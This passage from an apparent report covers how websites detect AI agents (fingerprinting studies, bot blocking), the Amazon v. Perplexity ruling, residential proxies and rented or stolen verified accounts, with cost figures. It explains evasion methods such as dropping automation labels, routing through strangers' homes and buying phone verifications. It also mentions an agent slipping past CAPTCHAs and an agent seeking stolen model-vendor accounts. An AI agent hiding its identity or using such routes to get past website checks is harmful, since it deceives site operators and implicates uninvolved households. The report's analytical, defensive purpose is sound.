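ChatGPT's agent is easy to recognise because it runs in OpenAI's cloud. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Three agents that ran on the researchers' own Mac were much harder to tell apart by their browser details, because all three reported exactly the Mac's details.

The agents' behaviour distinguished them from people more clearly. In the same tests, people left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, while agents that typed left less than 10. Other agents pasted their text or filled in the form directly. Agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to the item being clicked, whereas people moved the pointer across the screen.

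### Three fingerprinting studies from 2026

In three studies from 2026, researchers tried combining these signals into a "fingerprint" that identifies an agent. The studies are *FP-Agent*, one by Fayolle and colleagues, and *Whose Agent Are You?* by Kang, Jeong and colleagues. All three teams built their own websites, recorded visits by agents and people, and trained a program to tell which agent or person had made each visit.

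| Study | Agents | People | Accuracy with all signals | People mistaken for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7, with 1,000 runs each | 56 students on their own computers | 100% | None in the test |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6, plus simpler bots | The researchers, on two laptops | 99.3% | Almost none |
| Kang and colleagues | 6, with 30 runs each | 30 people on one laptop | 100% | None |

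These results are impressive, but the task would be harder on a real website. Each program had to choose from a short list of agents it had already seen, whereas a website also receives newly released agents and visitors using many kinds of computers.

Fayolle and colleagues got only 60% accuracy from network addresses and 45% from connection greetings. Using both raised accuracy to 81%, but agents running on the researchers' laptops still overlapped with one another and with people. Adding browser details separated nearly all the visitors, because even local agents tended to start the browser with slightly unusual settings. But all the human visits came from two Linux laptops, so it is unclear how well the method would recognise a person using a different computer. The 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study also shared one laptop, though behaviour alone was enough to identify every visitor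 there.

Wang and colleagues, who used the most varied human group, trained the program on two tasks, such as booking a flight and shopping, and tested it on a third, such as posting in a forum. On the new task, the score for behaviour alone fell from almost 1, which would mean no mistakes, to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser details included, it was between 0.93 and 0.97. A website with an unusual layout would probably need to collect its own examples of agents and people.

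Detection by behaviour also takes time. In *FP-Agent*, accuracy levelled off after about a minute with all the signals and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Kang and colleagues' program scored only a little over 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests. An agent reading one page could be gone before the site could classify it. An agent filling in a long order form would give the site more behaviour to analyse.

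The signals may also change as agents improve. Kang and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the mouse between clicks and typed one character at a time, which the agents in *FP-Agent* mostly didn't do. The two teams tested different versions and measured movement differently, so it's hard to tell how much the agents had changed. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents become more like people and websites look for subtler differences.

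Fayolle and colleagues included OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, in their study. It got past every defence they tried, including two CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy only for humans) and Cloudflare's free tools, but their own program could recognise it. Websites could therefore probably catch more agents than they do now, at least until the agents change.

### What happens when a website gets it wrong

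Even a small rate of false alarms can affect many people, because most websites have far more human visitors than unidentified agents. Suppose an online shop gets 100,000 visits a day, of which 2,000 are from unidentified agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The shop would refuse 1,900 agent visits and 980 human visits, so about a third of the visits it refused would be from people.

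The fingerprinting studies are too small to show that real false-alarm rates would be lower than this. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of people would have a better than even chance of flagging no one in a group of 30. The people in these studies were also mostly students or the researchers themselves. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may hardly move the mouse, and a password manager fills in forms instantly, as some agents do. A website that relied on behaviour might mistake either for an agent.

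An extra check does less damage than a refusal when the detector is wrong. Most of the shop's 980 wrongly flagged visitors could carry on shopping if asked to enter a code from their phone, but many would go elsewhere if shown an error page. A website with an uncertain detector therefore has good reason to refuse service outright only in clear cases.

Researchers who use automated browsers already run into these defences. For *Detecting Bot Detection* (June 2026), Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser setups. Three setups were each blocked on about 7% of sites, and the fourth, a version of Chromium running without a visible window, was blocked on 15%. The researchers attributed the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the blocked sites. The rest may have had other causes, such as restrictions on visitors from certain countries. Sites on Cloudflare's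 network were among the most likely to block at least one setup, and 37% of them did so.

Much of this blocking depended on the browser's label identifying it as automated. By default, Chromium without a window labels itself "HeadlessChrome". The researchers revisited the sites that had blocked only this setup, using an ordinary Chrome label instead. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (about three-quarters) let the browser in. This would give an agent's operator an obvious reason to remove a label that identifies it as automated.

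Blocking can also distort research on the web. A researcher using an automated browser to count how many websites track their visitors cannot observe tracking on sites that refuse the browser. Gundelach and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on which company delivers the site, so the missing sites are not a random sample. Of 81 studies published from 2020 to 2025 that used automated browsers, 83% did not discuss blocking.

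These figures probably overstate what a home user's agent would experience. Gundelach and colleagues made all their visits from a German data centre, and some websites treat data-centre addresses as suspicious. The study also included no ordinary human visitors for comparison.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep an agent out through the law as well as technology. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can search for and buy products. In November 2025 Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon said it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's.

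Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and on a similar California law. It had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. As an article on the legal site Mondaq explains, the court held that a platform could withdraw a company's permission to access it even if users had willingly shared their passwords with the company, and that the company broke the law if it continued after a formal demand to stop.

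On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported Perplexity's argument on appeal. Their joint brief warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

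On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes much of the court's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation.
2. Comet's assistant is software. However advanced it may be, the court wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."
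3. Customers tell the assistant what to do, and it reaches Amazon through their own computers. The customers are therefore the ones who access Amazon.
4. Since Perplexity does not access Amazon's computers, Amazon is unlikely to win its CFAA claim against the company.

The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges said the Facebook case was different because Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing the site. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. The CFAA is partly a criminal law, and courts generally resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused.

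MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place. In that ruling, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

The decision is important because it was the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But it is narrow. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. The decision was not a final judgment, and the case went back to the lower court.

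The outcome could be different for agents that run on a company's own machines. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks courts will now look closely at what each company does to help its users. A company may do enough for a court to treat it as the one accessing the website, though nobody has yet defined how much is enough. A company that runs the browser in its own data centre seems closer to that threshold than one whose customers run it at home.

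### What websites can still do

The August ruling removes, at least for now, one way for Amazon to get a court to keep Perplexity out. It doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet, and Amazon can still act in two other ways.

Amazon can enforce its contract with customers. The court said in a footnote that its decision does not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could warn a customer who uses an undisclosed agent, or close the account. This would be awkward commercially, because the customer is presumably trying to buy something. Goldman also worries that if many websites did the same, people could face legal trouble for breaking terms they had never read. But he asks why the law shouldn't support a website that has made its wishes so clear.

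Amazon can also block software it recognises, as it has done with Meta's Muse, or ask customers to confirm a purchase. But it told the court that it couldn't distinguish Comet from a person. Unless its detection improves, a ban on undisclosed agents will mainly affect customers whose agents it can already recognise.

When someone runs OpenClaw at home, a website has no company like Perplexity to sue. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the operator would normally be the one accessing the site. If the agent logs in to Amazon as its operator, Amazon knows whose account it is and can close it without identifying the software. GitHub could have closed MJ Rathbun's account in the same way, although the operator could then have opened another under a new name. A recipe site that doesn't require a login has no account to close, so it has to detect the agent or apply limits to all its readers.

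## Residential proxies and anonymizing networks

A website that wants to keep out unidentified agents often starts by checking whether the visitor's network address belongs to a data centre, because few people browse from one. An operator can get around this by sending the agent's requests through a residential proxy, so that they appear to come from an ordinary home. The people who live there often don't know that a company is renting out their connection.

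### How a request passes through a stranger's home

Suppose an operator runs an agent on a rented server in Frankfurt and wants it to look like a shopper in Ohio.

1. The operator buys access from a proxy seller and chooses a location. Buyers can pick a country, a state or even a city, according to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*.
2. The agent sends its request to the seller's system, which forwards it to a device in an Ohio home, such as a TV streaming box.
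3. Software on the device sends the request to the website over the home's internet connection.
4. The website replies to the home, and the device passes the reply back to the agent.

The website sees only the Ohio address, not the Frankfurt one. The FBI warns that criminals with a stolen bank login use proxies in the victim's city so the bank is less likely to find the login suspicious. But a proxy changes only the address. The website still receives the browser's details and the agent's typing, so the detection methods in the fingerprinting studies could still work.

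Several companies may operate between the agent's operator and the home. Adam Cassar, a co-founder of the security company Peakhour, describes a chain in which one company recruits the device, another adds it to a pool, and a reseller sells access under a different name. The reseller may not know whose device carried a particular request. If MJ Rathbun's operator used such a service, GitHub's login history would point to a household that had nothing to do with the agent.

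### How proxies differ from VPNs and Tor

People also hide their addresses with virtual private networks (VPNs) and Tor. A commercial VPN encrypts a customer's traffic as far as the VPN company's server, which forwards it from its own address. Tor is a free network that passes traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers, so that nobody running a single relay can see both who the user is and which website they are visiting.

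| Service | Address the website sees | Who could link the user to the website | How easily a website can recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial VPN | Usually a data centre's | The VPN company | Fairly easily |
| Tor | The last relay's | No single relay | Very easily, because Tor publishes these addresses |
| Residential proxy | A home's or a phone's | The proxy seller, if it keeps records | With difficulty |

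Tor protects its users' identities best but does little to make them look like ordinary visitors. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) counted 1,597 relays from which traffic leaves Tor, so a website can block them all with a short list. The security company Spur told the news site Krebs on Security (2025) that it had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. The number of devices is far smaller, because internet providers regularly give homes new addresses, but a website would still have to recognise each address while it was in use.

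### Why blocking an address hits the household

A family and a proxy customer can use the same home connection at the same moment, so a shop that blocks the Ohio address turns away the family along with the agent. The agent can switch to another home's connection for its next request, but the family normally has only one. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), adds that these addresses are hard to rate for risk because they change hands often and households use the internet so differently.

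On mobile networks, many people can share one IP address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) uses Mali, Algeria and Ethiopia as test cases because many people there rely on phones and addresses are scarce. Blocking a shared address could shut out many subscribers whose phones have never carried proxy traffic.

Per-address rate limits have a similar weakness. If a website allows 60 requests an hour from each address, a scraper using 1,000 home connections, each with its own address, can make 60,000 requests an hour without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit enough to stop the scraper would also block a family with several people browsing at once.

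Google's response is apparently narrower. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports that Google Search now shows a puzzle to visitors from known proxy addresses only if their browser has no cookies or history. Most family members would have cookies from earlier visits and so avoid the puzzle. A scraper could keep cookies too, but doing so across thousands of browsers takes more work.

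Whittaker (2026) warns in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* that an internet provider may cut off a household whose connection is used as a proxy, or the FBI may visit. Offices are also exposed. Sundvall and Brunsdon, who work at the network security company Infoblox, found that over 65% of its cloud customers had contacted proxy services' domains in 2026. They point out that if an attack came through an office's connection, the victim would correctly trace it there, and the business would have to show that someone else had sent the traffic.

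### What a proxy cannot forge

A proxy can get an agent past a blocklist, which admits everyone except known offenders, but not past a list of approved agents, because it can't produce a valid signature without the right private key. If a shop's channel for agents accepts only requests signed with registered keys, it will refuse an unregistered agent whatever IP address it uses. A registered agent can use a proxy and still identify itself, because the signature is sent with the request.

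The unregistered agent can still try the shop's ordinary website, where a residential IP address removes one of the easiest clues that the visitor is an agent.

### How homes join the network

Some people knowingly join residential proxy networks. Honeygain, for example, pays users to share their spare bandwidth. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* that it is popular with students. Proxy companies also pay developers to include proxy code in their apps. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a Pac-Man game for smart TVs that lets players choose between watching ads and letting the TV relay strangers' traffic.

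This code is common in smart TV apps. Spur unpacked 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung TVs and found it in 2,058 of them, about a third, PPC Land reports. The study didn't measure how many TVs were relaying traffic. Bright Data, the company behind most of the code, says that every user opts in on a dedicated screen. Spur replies that one prompt in a TV app is not enough, especially when a child may accept it. The app Petflix uses up to 200 GB of data a month, according to TechNadu's *Free Smart TV Apps Embed Bright Data SDK*.

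Other people have no real choice. The FBI lists free VPN apps that bury the arrangement in their terms of service, pirated games and films that carry malware, and devices that criminals infect before sale. In November 2026 Google and its partners acted against a network of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware itself, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

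It is unclear how many homes fall into each group. IST writes that very few devices in these networks have malware and that most run seemingly normal apps, which is hard to reconcile with the millions of hijacked devices that investigators have since found. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since a screensaver that quietly relays traffic could count as malware or as a seemingly normal app.

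### What access costs

Residential proxies typically cost around $3 per gigabyte, according to Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*. If an average web page takes 3 MB, that is about one cent a page. Bitsight also reports that many sellers ask for no customer information and accept cryptocurrency.

| Task | Data | Cost at $3 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a short comment on a page already open | Well under 1 MB | A small fraction of a cent |
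| An agent reading 300 pages in a day | 0.9 GB | $2.70 |
| Copying a million full pages | 3,000 GB | $9,000 |
| Copying a million pages without images, at 0.3 MB each | 300 GB | $900 |

A residential IP address is a minor expense for someone using a single agent to harass a person or post a few fake reviews. The cost is noticeable for a large scraper, although skipping images reduces it.

Operators can use residential proxies without dealing with a proxy seller. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for agents, offered them as an option in 2025, and agents used residential IP addresses in one of the 2026 fingerprinting studies. TollBit (2026), which helps websites charge AI companies for access, catalogued the evasion methods of nearly 40 scraping companies. These methods include residential proxies, and the companies charge up to $22.50 per thousand pages. Their customers may use a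 stranger's connection without choosing to or knowing it.

### The IPIDEA takedown

In January 2026 Google took down the domains that IPIDEA, a Chinese company and one of the largest proxy sellers, used to control devices and market its service. The takedown put at least 13 brands offline, as Babu reported for Reuters in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*. Google had seen more than 550 hacking and espionage groups use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Google estimated that the takedown removed millions of devices from IPIDEA's network.

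IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*, which tracked more than 110 proxy networks, found that rival sellers offered about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses at the same time. Google (2026) later acknowledged that IPIDEA recovered by buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. Some of its customers evidently went to NetNut, a rival owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) quotes Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, as saying that NetNut had "gained significant popularity" after the takedown and matched IPIDEA in size, quality and price.

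### The NetNut takedown

On 2 July 2026 the FBI, working with Google and other companies, seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google estimated that the network included at least 2 million devices and said that 316 groups of attackers had used it in one week in June. Alarum disputes the allegations. On 3 July, Alarum said that no authority had formally contacted it (Karatas 2026, *NetNut Takedown*). Its shares fell by more than 70% (Globes, *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe*).

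Layer3 Intel, which monitors proxy networks, was sending about 2 million requests an hour through NetNut when the seizure began. The number of addresses it saw each hour dropped from about 1.2 million to almost none by 5 July. Layer3 Intel then checked how many of the 33 million addresses NetNut had used in its last 30 days appeared on other networks in the next 14 days. Because addresses come and go even without a takedown, it repeated the analysis with an earlier cutoff of 4 June.

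| Last seen on NetNut | Reappeared elsewhere, June comparison | Reappeared elsewhere after the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days before the cutoff | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days | 37.1% | 35.2% |

At the June rates, about 17.96 million addresses would have reappeared. Layer3 Intel found 16.90 million, so the takedown seems to have removed about 1.06 million addresses from the wider market, or 3% of NetNut's total. Google's estimate that NetNut lost millions of devices could still be right, because other sellers may have kept access to most of them.

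Cassar considers the comparison useful but warns against treating addresses as devices. The address of a hijacked TV box could pass to a neighbour whose phone runs a different proxy app, and Layer3 Intel would count it as having reappeared. Layer3 Intel also used only one comparison date and gave no margin of error. The data do show that NetNut's service collapsed and that most of its recent addresses soon turned up with competitors.

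A lasting rise in prices would be better evidence that supply had shrunk, but Layer3 Intel tracked addresses, not prices. By 18 July, Bright Data was offering a free trial on a page titled "Netnut Alternative", so at least one large competitor thought it had spare capacity.

In the November action against Videostrong, Google targeted the domains and servers that the company used to control its TV boxes and install more malware on them. Experts involved in the takedown expected it to cut the network off from more than 10 million other infected devices. But taking down servers does not remove software already on a device, so proxy companies whose code Videostrong had installed may still be able to reach some of the boxes.

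### Lawful uses and proposed rules

Companies use residential proxies to compare prices, test apps and check that advertisements appear where they should. A consumer group could use them to find out whether an airline quotes different fares to customers in different cities. Home connections can also help people get around censorship. Tor's Snowflake, for example, lets volunteers relay traffic through their browsers, so a censor sees a connection to an ordinary home instead of a known Tor relay.

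Proposals to regulate the market would place duties on different companies:

- **Proxy sellers would check their customers.** Massive, itself a proxy seller, recommends verifying a buyer's identity and reviewing the intended use before giving full access. It also wants sellers to be able to cut off any customer immediately.
- **Sellers would prove that device owners had agreed.** Google says claims of ethical sourcing need auditable proof. Cassar would have auditors pick individual connections and trace each one to a record of consent.
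- **App stores and shops would stop supplying the devices.** IST sees them as key points of leverage. LG has told developers to remove proxy code or face suspension, and Samsung has also banned it.
- **Automated visitors would identify themselves.** TollBit supports a bill to require this and argues that complying would be much cheaper than hiding.

Customer checks would matter most for attribution, since the seller may be the only company that can link a request to a buyer. Bright Data and other large sellers say they already check their customers. But hCaptcha's *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* argues that sellers like resale because it distances them from the final customer. A rule requiring these checks would therefore have to cover resellers and require each company in the chain to keep records. Even then, a verified buyer could let someone else use the account.

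Consent is also hard to prove when sellers share devices. Layer3 Intel found that 59% of the addresses it observed at Bright Data also appeared on at least one competing network other than NetNut, and concludes that Bright Data cannot vouch for those homes. Cassar disputes that inference because an address does not show what its owner agreed to, and one person may have knowingly installed two apps.

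Some security professionals would go further than any of these rules. One company's security chief told Whittaker that the lawful uses do not justify the harm. But a ban would also affect researchers and people avoiding censorship. Strict identity checks could endanger people avoiding censorship if their government obtained the seller's records.

Layer3 Intel has a different objection, that Google benefits from deciding which networks to pursue. Competitors need home IP addresses to copy Google's search results on a large scale, and Layer3 Intel says Bright Data stopped sending residential traffic to Google around the time of the NetNut seizure. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that Google chose its targets for its own benefit. Two weeks before the seizure, three security companies had published evidence tying NetNut to hijacked devices. Having a regulator or court apply the same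 consent standard to every seller, including Bright Data, would address much of this objection.

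## Borrowed, rented and stolen verified accounts

A residential proxy gives an agent a household's network address, but many services also require an account that a real person has verified. Operators can borrow, rent or steal such accounts. The credential is then genuine, but it identifies someone who isn't running the agent.

### Whose name is on the account

An operator can come by someone else's verified account in several ways, which leave investigators with different leads.

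| Where the account comes from | What the named person can tell an investigator | Would they report the misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A willing lender, who lets the operator use an account in their name | Who contacted and paid them | Unlikely, since they earn money from it and may be liable |
| A paid stand-in, who passes the check and hands the account over | Usually only who recruited them | Unlikely |
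| A deceived person, who thinks the check is for something else | The false story and who told it | Yes, once they realise |
| A victim of hacking or identity theft | Almost nothing | Yes, once they notice |

If GitHub had required proof of identity, MJ Rathbun's operator could have paid a student $50 to provide it. A court could then have learned the student's name from GitHub, and the student might have kept the operator's messages or a record of the payment. If the operator had used a stolen passport instead, the court would have reached a victim who knew nothing about the operator. But a stolen account may stop working as soon as its owner complains, whereas someone who lends an account has a reason to keep it working.

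Some agents already seek out stolen access, such as the one that Symantec's decoy captured, whose targets included companies' paid accounts with model vendors.

### What a phone verification costs

Most platforms check new users by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards let buyers receive a code on one of their numbers, which is often enough to open an account. Researchers at Cambridge track what the sellers charge on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages, with the country figures covering the year to July 2025:

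| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr and Shopify | $0.08 |

The real cost is higher because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller's numbers and over 90% with another's. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first seller and $0.29 with the second. Much of the difference arose because the first seller used virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise, while the second used physical SIM cards, whose numbers look like any other customer's.

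The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. But these rules give little protection to a website that accepts foreign numbers, since buyers can choose a cheaper country. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a foreign number stands out. Prices for accounts on these apps rose by an average of 15% and 12%, respectively, in the month before national elections, presumably because influence campaigns needed local numbers.

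The services listed in the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* include OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. An operator might therefore open an account with a model vendor using a phone number that can be traced only to a SIM seller. The prices for banks and exchanges are less informative, because a text message is only one part of these businesses' customer checks. *The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), a survey of ways to verify online users, puts the price of a fake ID at about $200.

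This trade is large and fairly open. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people mostly used disposable phone numbers to get around verification, and that messages for creating fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted more than 38,000 listings on public marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground ones.

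Stand-ins are also cheap. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), workers solve "are you human" puzzles for $1 to $4 per thousand. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a buyer who paid freelancers $251.90 to open 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Software that looks for many accounts created by the same person would probably miss these, because different people created them.

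### Renting out proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person exactly one account, often without learning the person's name. A service could use such a system to stop an operator from presenting 90 agents as 90 unrelated users. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines how proof of personhood worked at Idena, a blockchain project that launched in August 2019.

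Idena's users had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes every one to three weeks. Everyone took the test at the same time, so one person could rarely maintain more than one account, and bots failed the test during the period studied. Operators paid people to take it. One told the Idena team in December 2020 that he had found more than 500 people willing to take it or recruit others. The operators held the secret keys, so they controlled the accounts and the cryptocurrency that Idena paid its users.

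By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Ohlhaver and her co-authors inferred this from transactions, which suggested that operators held the keys in all of the 31 largest pools of accounts. Some users may have shared their keys willingly to avoid running the software themselves, but someone else still controlled their verified accounts. Nikulin, one of the co-authors, founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

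Idena discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings, which anyone with the key could withdraw by closing the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key and take the money after the sale, so buyers couldn't trust sellers. This didn't discourage rentals, because the operator often held the only key from the start.

Worldcoin scans people's irises to check that they are unique. A scan can show that a real person enrolled, but not who uses the account later. In May 2023 the company acknowledged that its credentials were also being traded, reportedly for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). It told Gizmodo that third parties were getting verified IDs, not iris scans. In August 2024 Singapore police arrested five people on suspicion of buying or selling Worldcoin accounts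 and tokens, ForkLog reports.

### The North Korean remote workers

In the best-documented large case of identity lending, North Korean workers have used borrowed and stolen American identities to get remote IT jobs, in breach of US sanctions. The US Treasury says these schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers*. An operator could get an AI agent work as a remote contractor in much the same way.

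The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men who let overseas workers use their names on résumés. The men helped the workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and opened bank accounts for the wages. Employers sent laptops to the men's homes, and the men installed software that let the workers control the laptops from abroad. Each employer saw a real name, a matching bank account, its own laptop and an American home connection, which is more than most identity schemes for agents would check.

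The people who lent their names or hosted laptops received a small share of the wages.

| Defendants | Identities used | Wages from employers | Payments to US helpers | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 | 5% |
| Wang, Wang and four other helpers | More than 80 stolen | More than $5 million | At least $696,000 | 14% |
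| Prince | False and stolen | More than $943,000 | $89,000 to Prince | 9% |
| Knoot | One stolen | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% |

The figures for the Wangs come from a June 2025 Justice Department announcement, and those for Prince and Knoot come from the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville for about 13 months, and his earnings averaged roughly $1,160 a month.

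Brokers can also supply identities in bulk. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities for use on freelance platforms. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, he managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in three US states to host computers. A US judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison.

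In Knoot's case, the verified name on the job belonged to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen, and most or all of the wages went onto his tax record. The FBI was able to arrest Knoot because the laptops' delivery address led to him, though he lied to investigators and destroyed evidence. Some of the money went to accounts associated with people in North Korea and China. The workers are much harder to arrest, and two North Koreans charged in Prince's case remain fugitives.

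### What an account adds to the cost of each action

If an account costs *c* and the service closes it after *n* actions, the account adds *c/n* to the cost of each action. A $5 account that sends 1,000 messages adds half a cent to the cost of each message. The table applies this formula to some of the prices above.

| What the operator pays for | Cost | Per action, if it lasts 10 actions | Per action, if it lasts 1,000 |
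|---|---|---|---|
| US phone verification | $0.26 | 2.6 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | 49 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Worldcoin credential | $30 | $3 | 3 cents |
| Fake ID | $200 | $20 | 20 cents |
| A month of Knoot's hosting | $1,160 | $116 | $1.16 |

Whether this deters someone depends on how much each action is worth to them. If a spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message, an extra half-cent makes the spam unprofitable. But a fraudster who takes $500 from one in every 10,000 people messaged earns an average of 5 cents a message, ten times the added cost. Someone with a grudge may need only one post and be happy to pay $5 for it.

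Services can raise the fraudster's cost per message by closing accounts sooner. An agent that sends 100 messages an hour and lasts ten hours gets 1,000 messages from its $5 account. If the service closes the account after half an hour, the agent gets 50, and each costs 10 cents, which is more than the fraudster earns per message. Limiting new accounts to five messages an hour would have the same effect even if the service still took ten hours to close them, but it would also frustrate new users who wanted to send more.

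Limits per person raise *c* instead. If a service bans only the account, the lender can verify another, perhaps for very little. If it bans the person, the operator has to find a new lender for each replacement, and 100 accounts at $30 each cost $3,000. But a permanent ban would also shut out victims of identity theft, so the service would need a reliable way for them to appeal.

The price of a verification can also overstate *c*, because one phone number may support several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost per account as *K/m + s*, where *K* is the price of a number, *m* is how many accounts it supports, and *s* is what the operator pays separately for each account. The paper uses prices from 2013 and 2014, including 42 cents for a SIM card that supports five accounts, and about half a cent per account for other costs.

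| For 60 accounts | Operator's total cost |
|---|---|
| One single-use code per account, at 14 cents each | $8.74 |
| SIM cards with five accounts each | $5.38 |
| SIM cards with a limit of three accounts each | $8.74 |

The limit of three raises the operator's cost by 62% and adds no cost for someone who needs one account, though it could inconvenience a large family with one phone. The service could get most of the same effect by charging for every account, but that would raise an honest user's cost from about 15 cents to 34 cents. Maleki and colleagues chose five accounts per SIM card as a lower bound, so the real saving from sharing may have been larger. A limit on one platform also doesn't reduce the saving from using the same SIM card on other platforms. Anton Dek, who co-leads the Cambridge research, says one card can serve hundreds of them.

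A platform's response can change the price of verified accounts. The price of Google-verified accounts fell by 30–40% while sellers were using free internet phone numbers, and recovered after Google penalised the providers whose numbers sellers abused most. Maleki and colleagues say the timing fits their model but doesn't prove the cause.

### Repeated checks, device binding and penalties

Repeated checks should work best against stolen accounts, because the thief can't easily produce the owner, and less well against lent ones, because the owner can come back for each check. Idena repeated its test every few weeks and still lost control of a large share of its accounts. The test took about half an hour, including preparation. Ohlhaver and her co-authors estimate a typical Indonesian wage of $0.72 an hour, at which an operator would pay 36 cents per test, or about $9 a year for one every two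 weeks. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) cites an FBI advisory saying that Americans who help North Korean workers will now appear on camera and submit fingerprints for them.

Device binding ties an account to one machine, for example by keeping the account's key in a security chip so that an operator can't copy it to another computer. It would not have stopped the North Korean workers, because they controlled the right laptop remotely. But unlike a password, it would force an operator to keep a physical machine running somewhere, which investigators can find and seize. In September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 Texas homes and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to Greig.

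Penalties for lenders can far exceed their earnings. Phagnasay received at least $3,450 for lending his name, and a judge ordered him to forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times as much. The three men's forfeiture orders total about the full $1.28 million in wages. Travis also got 12 months in prison, and Knoot and Prince got 18 months each.

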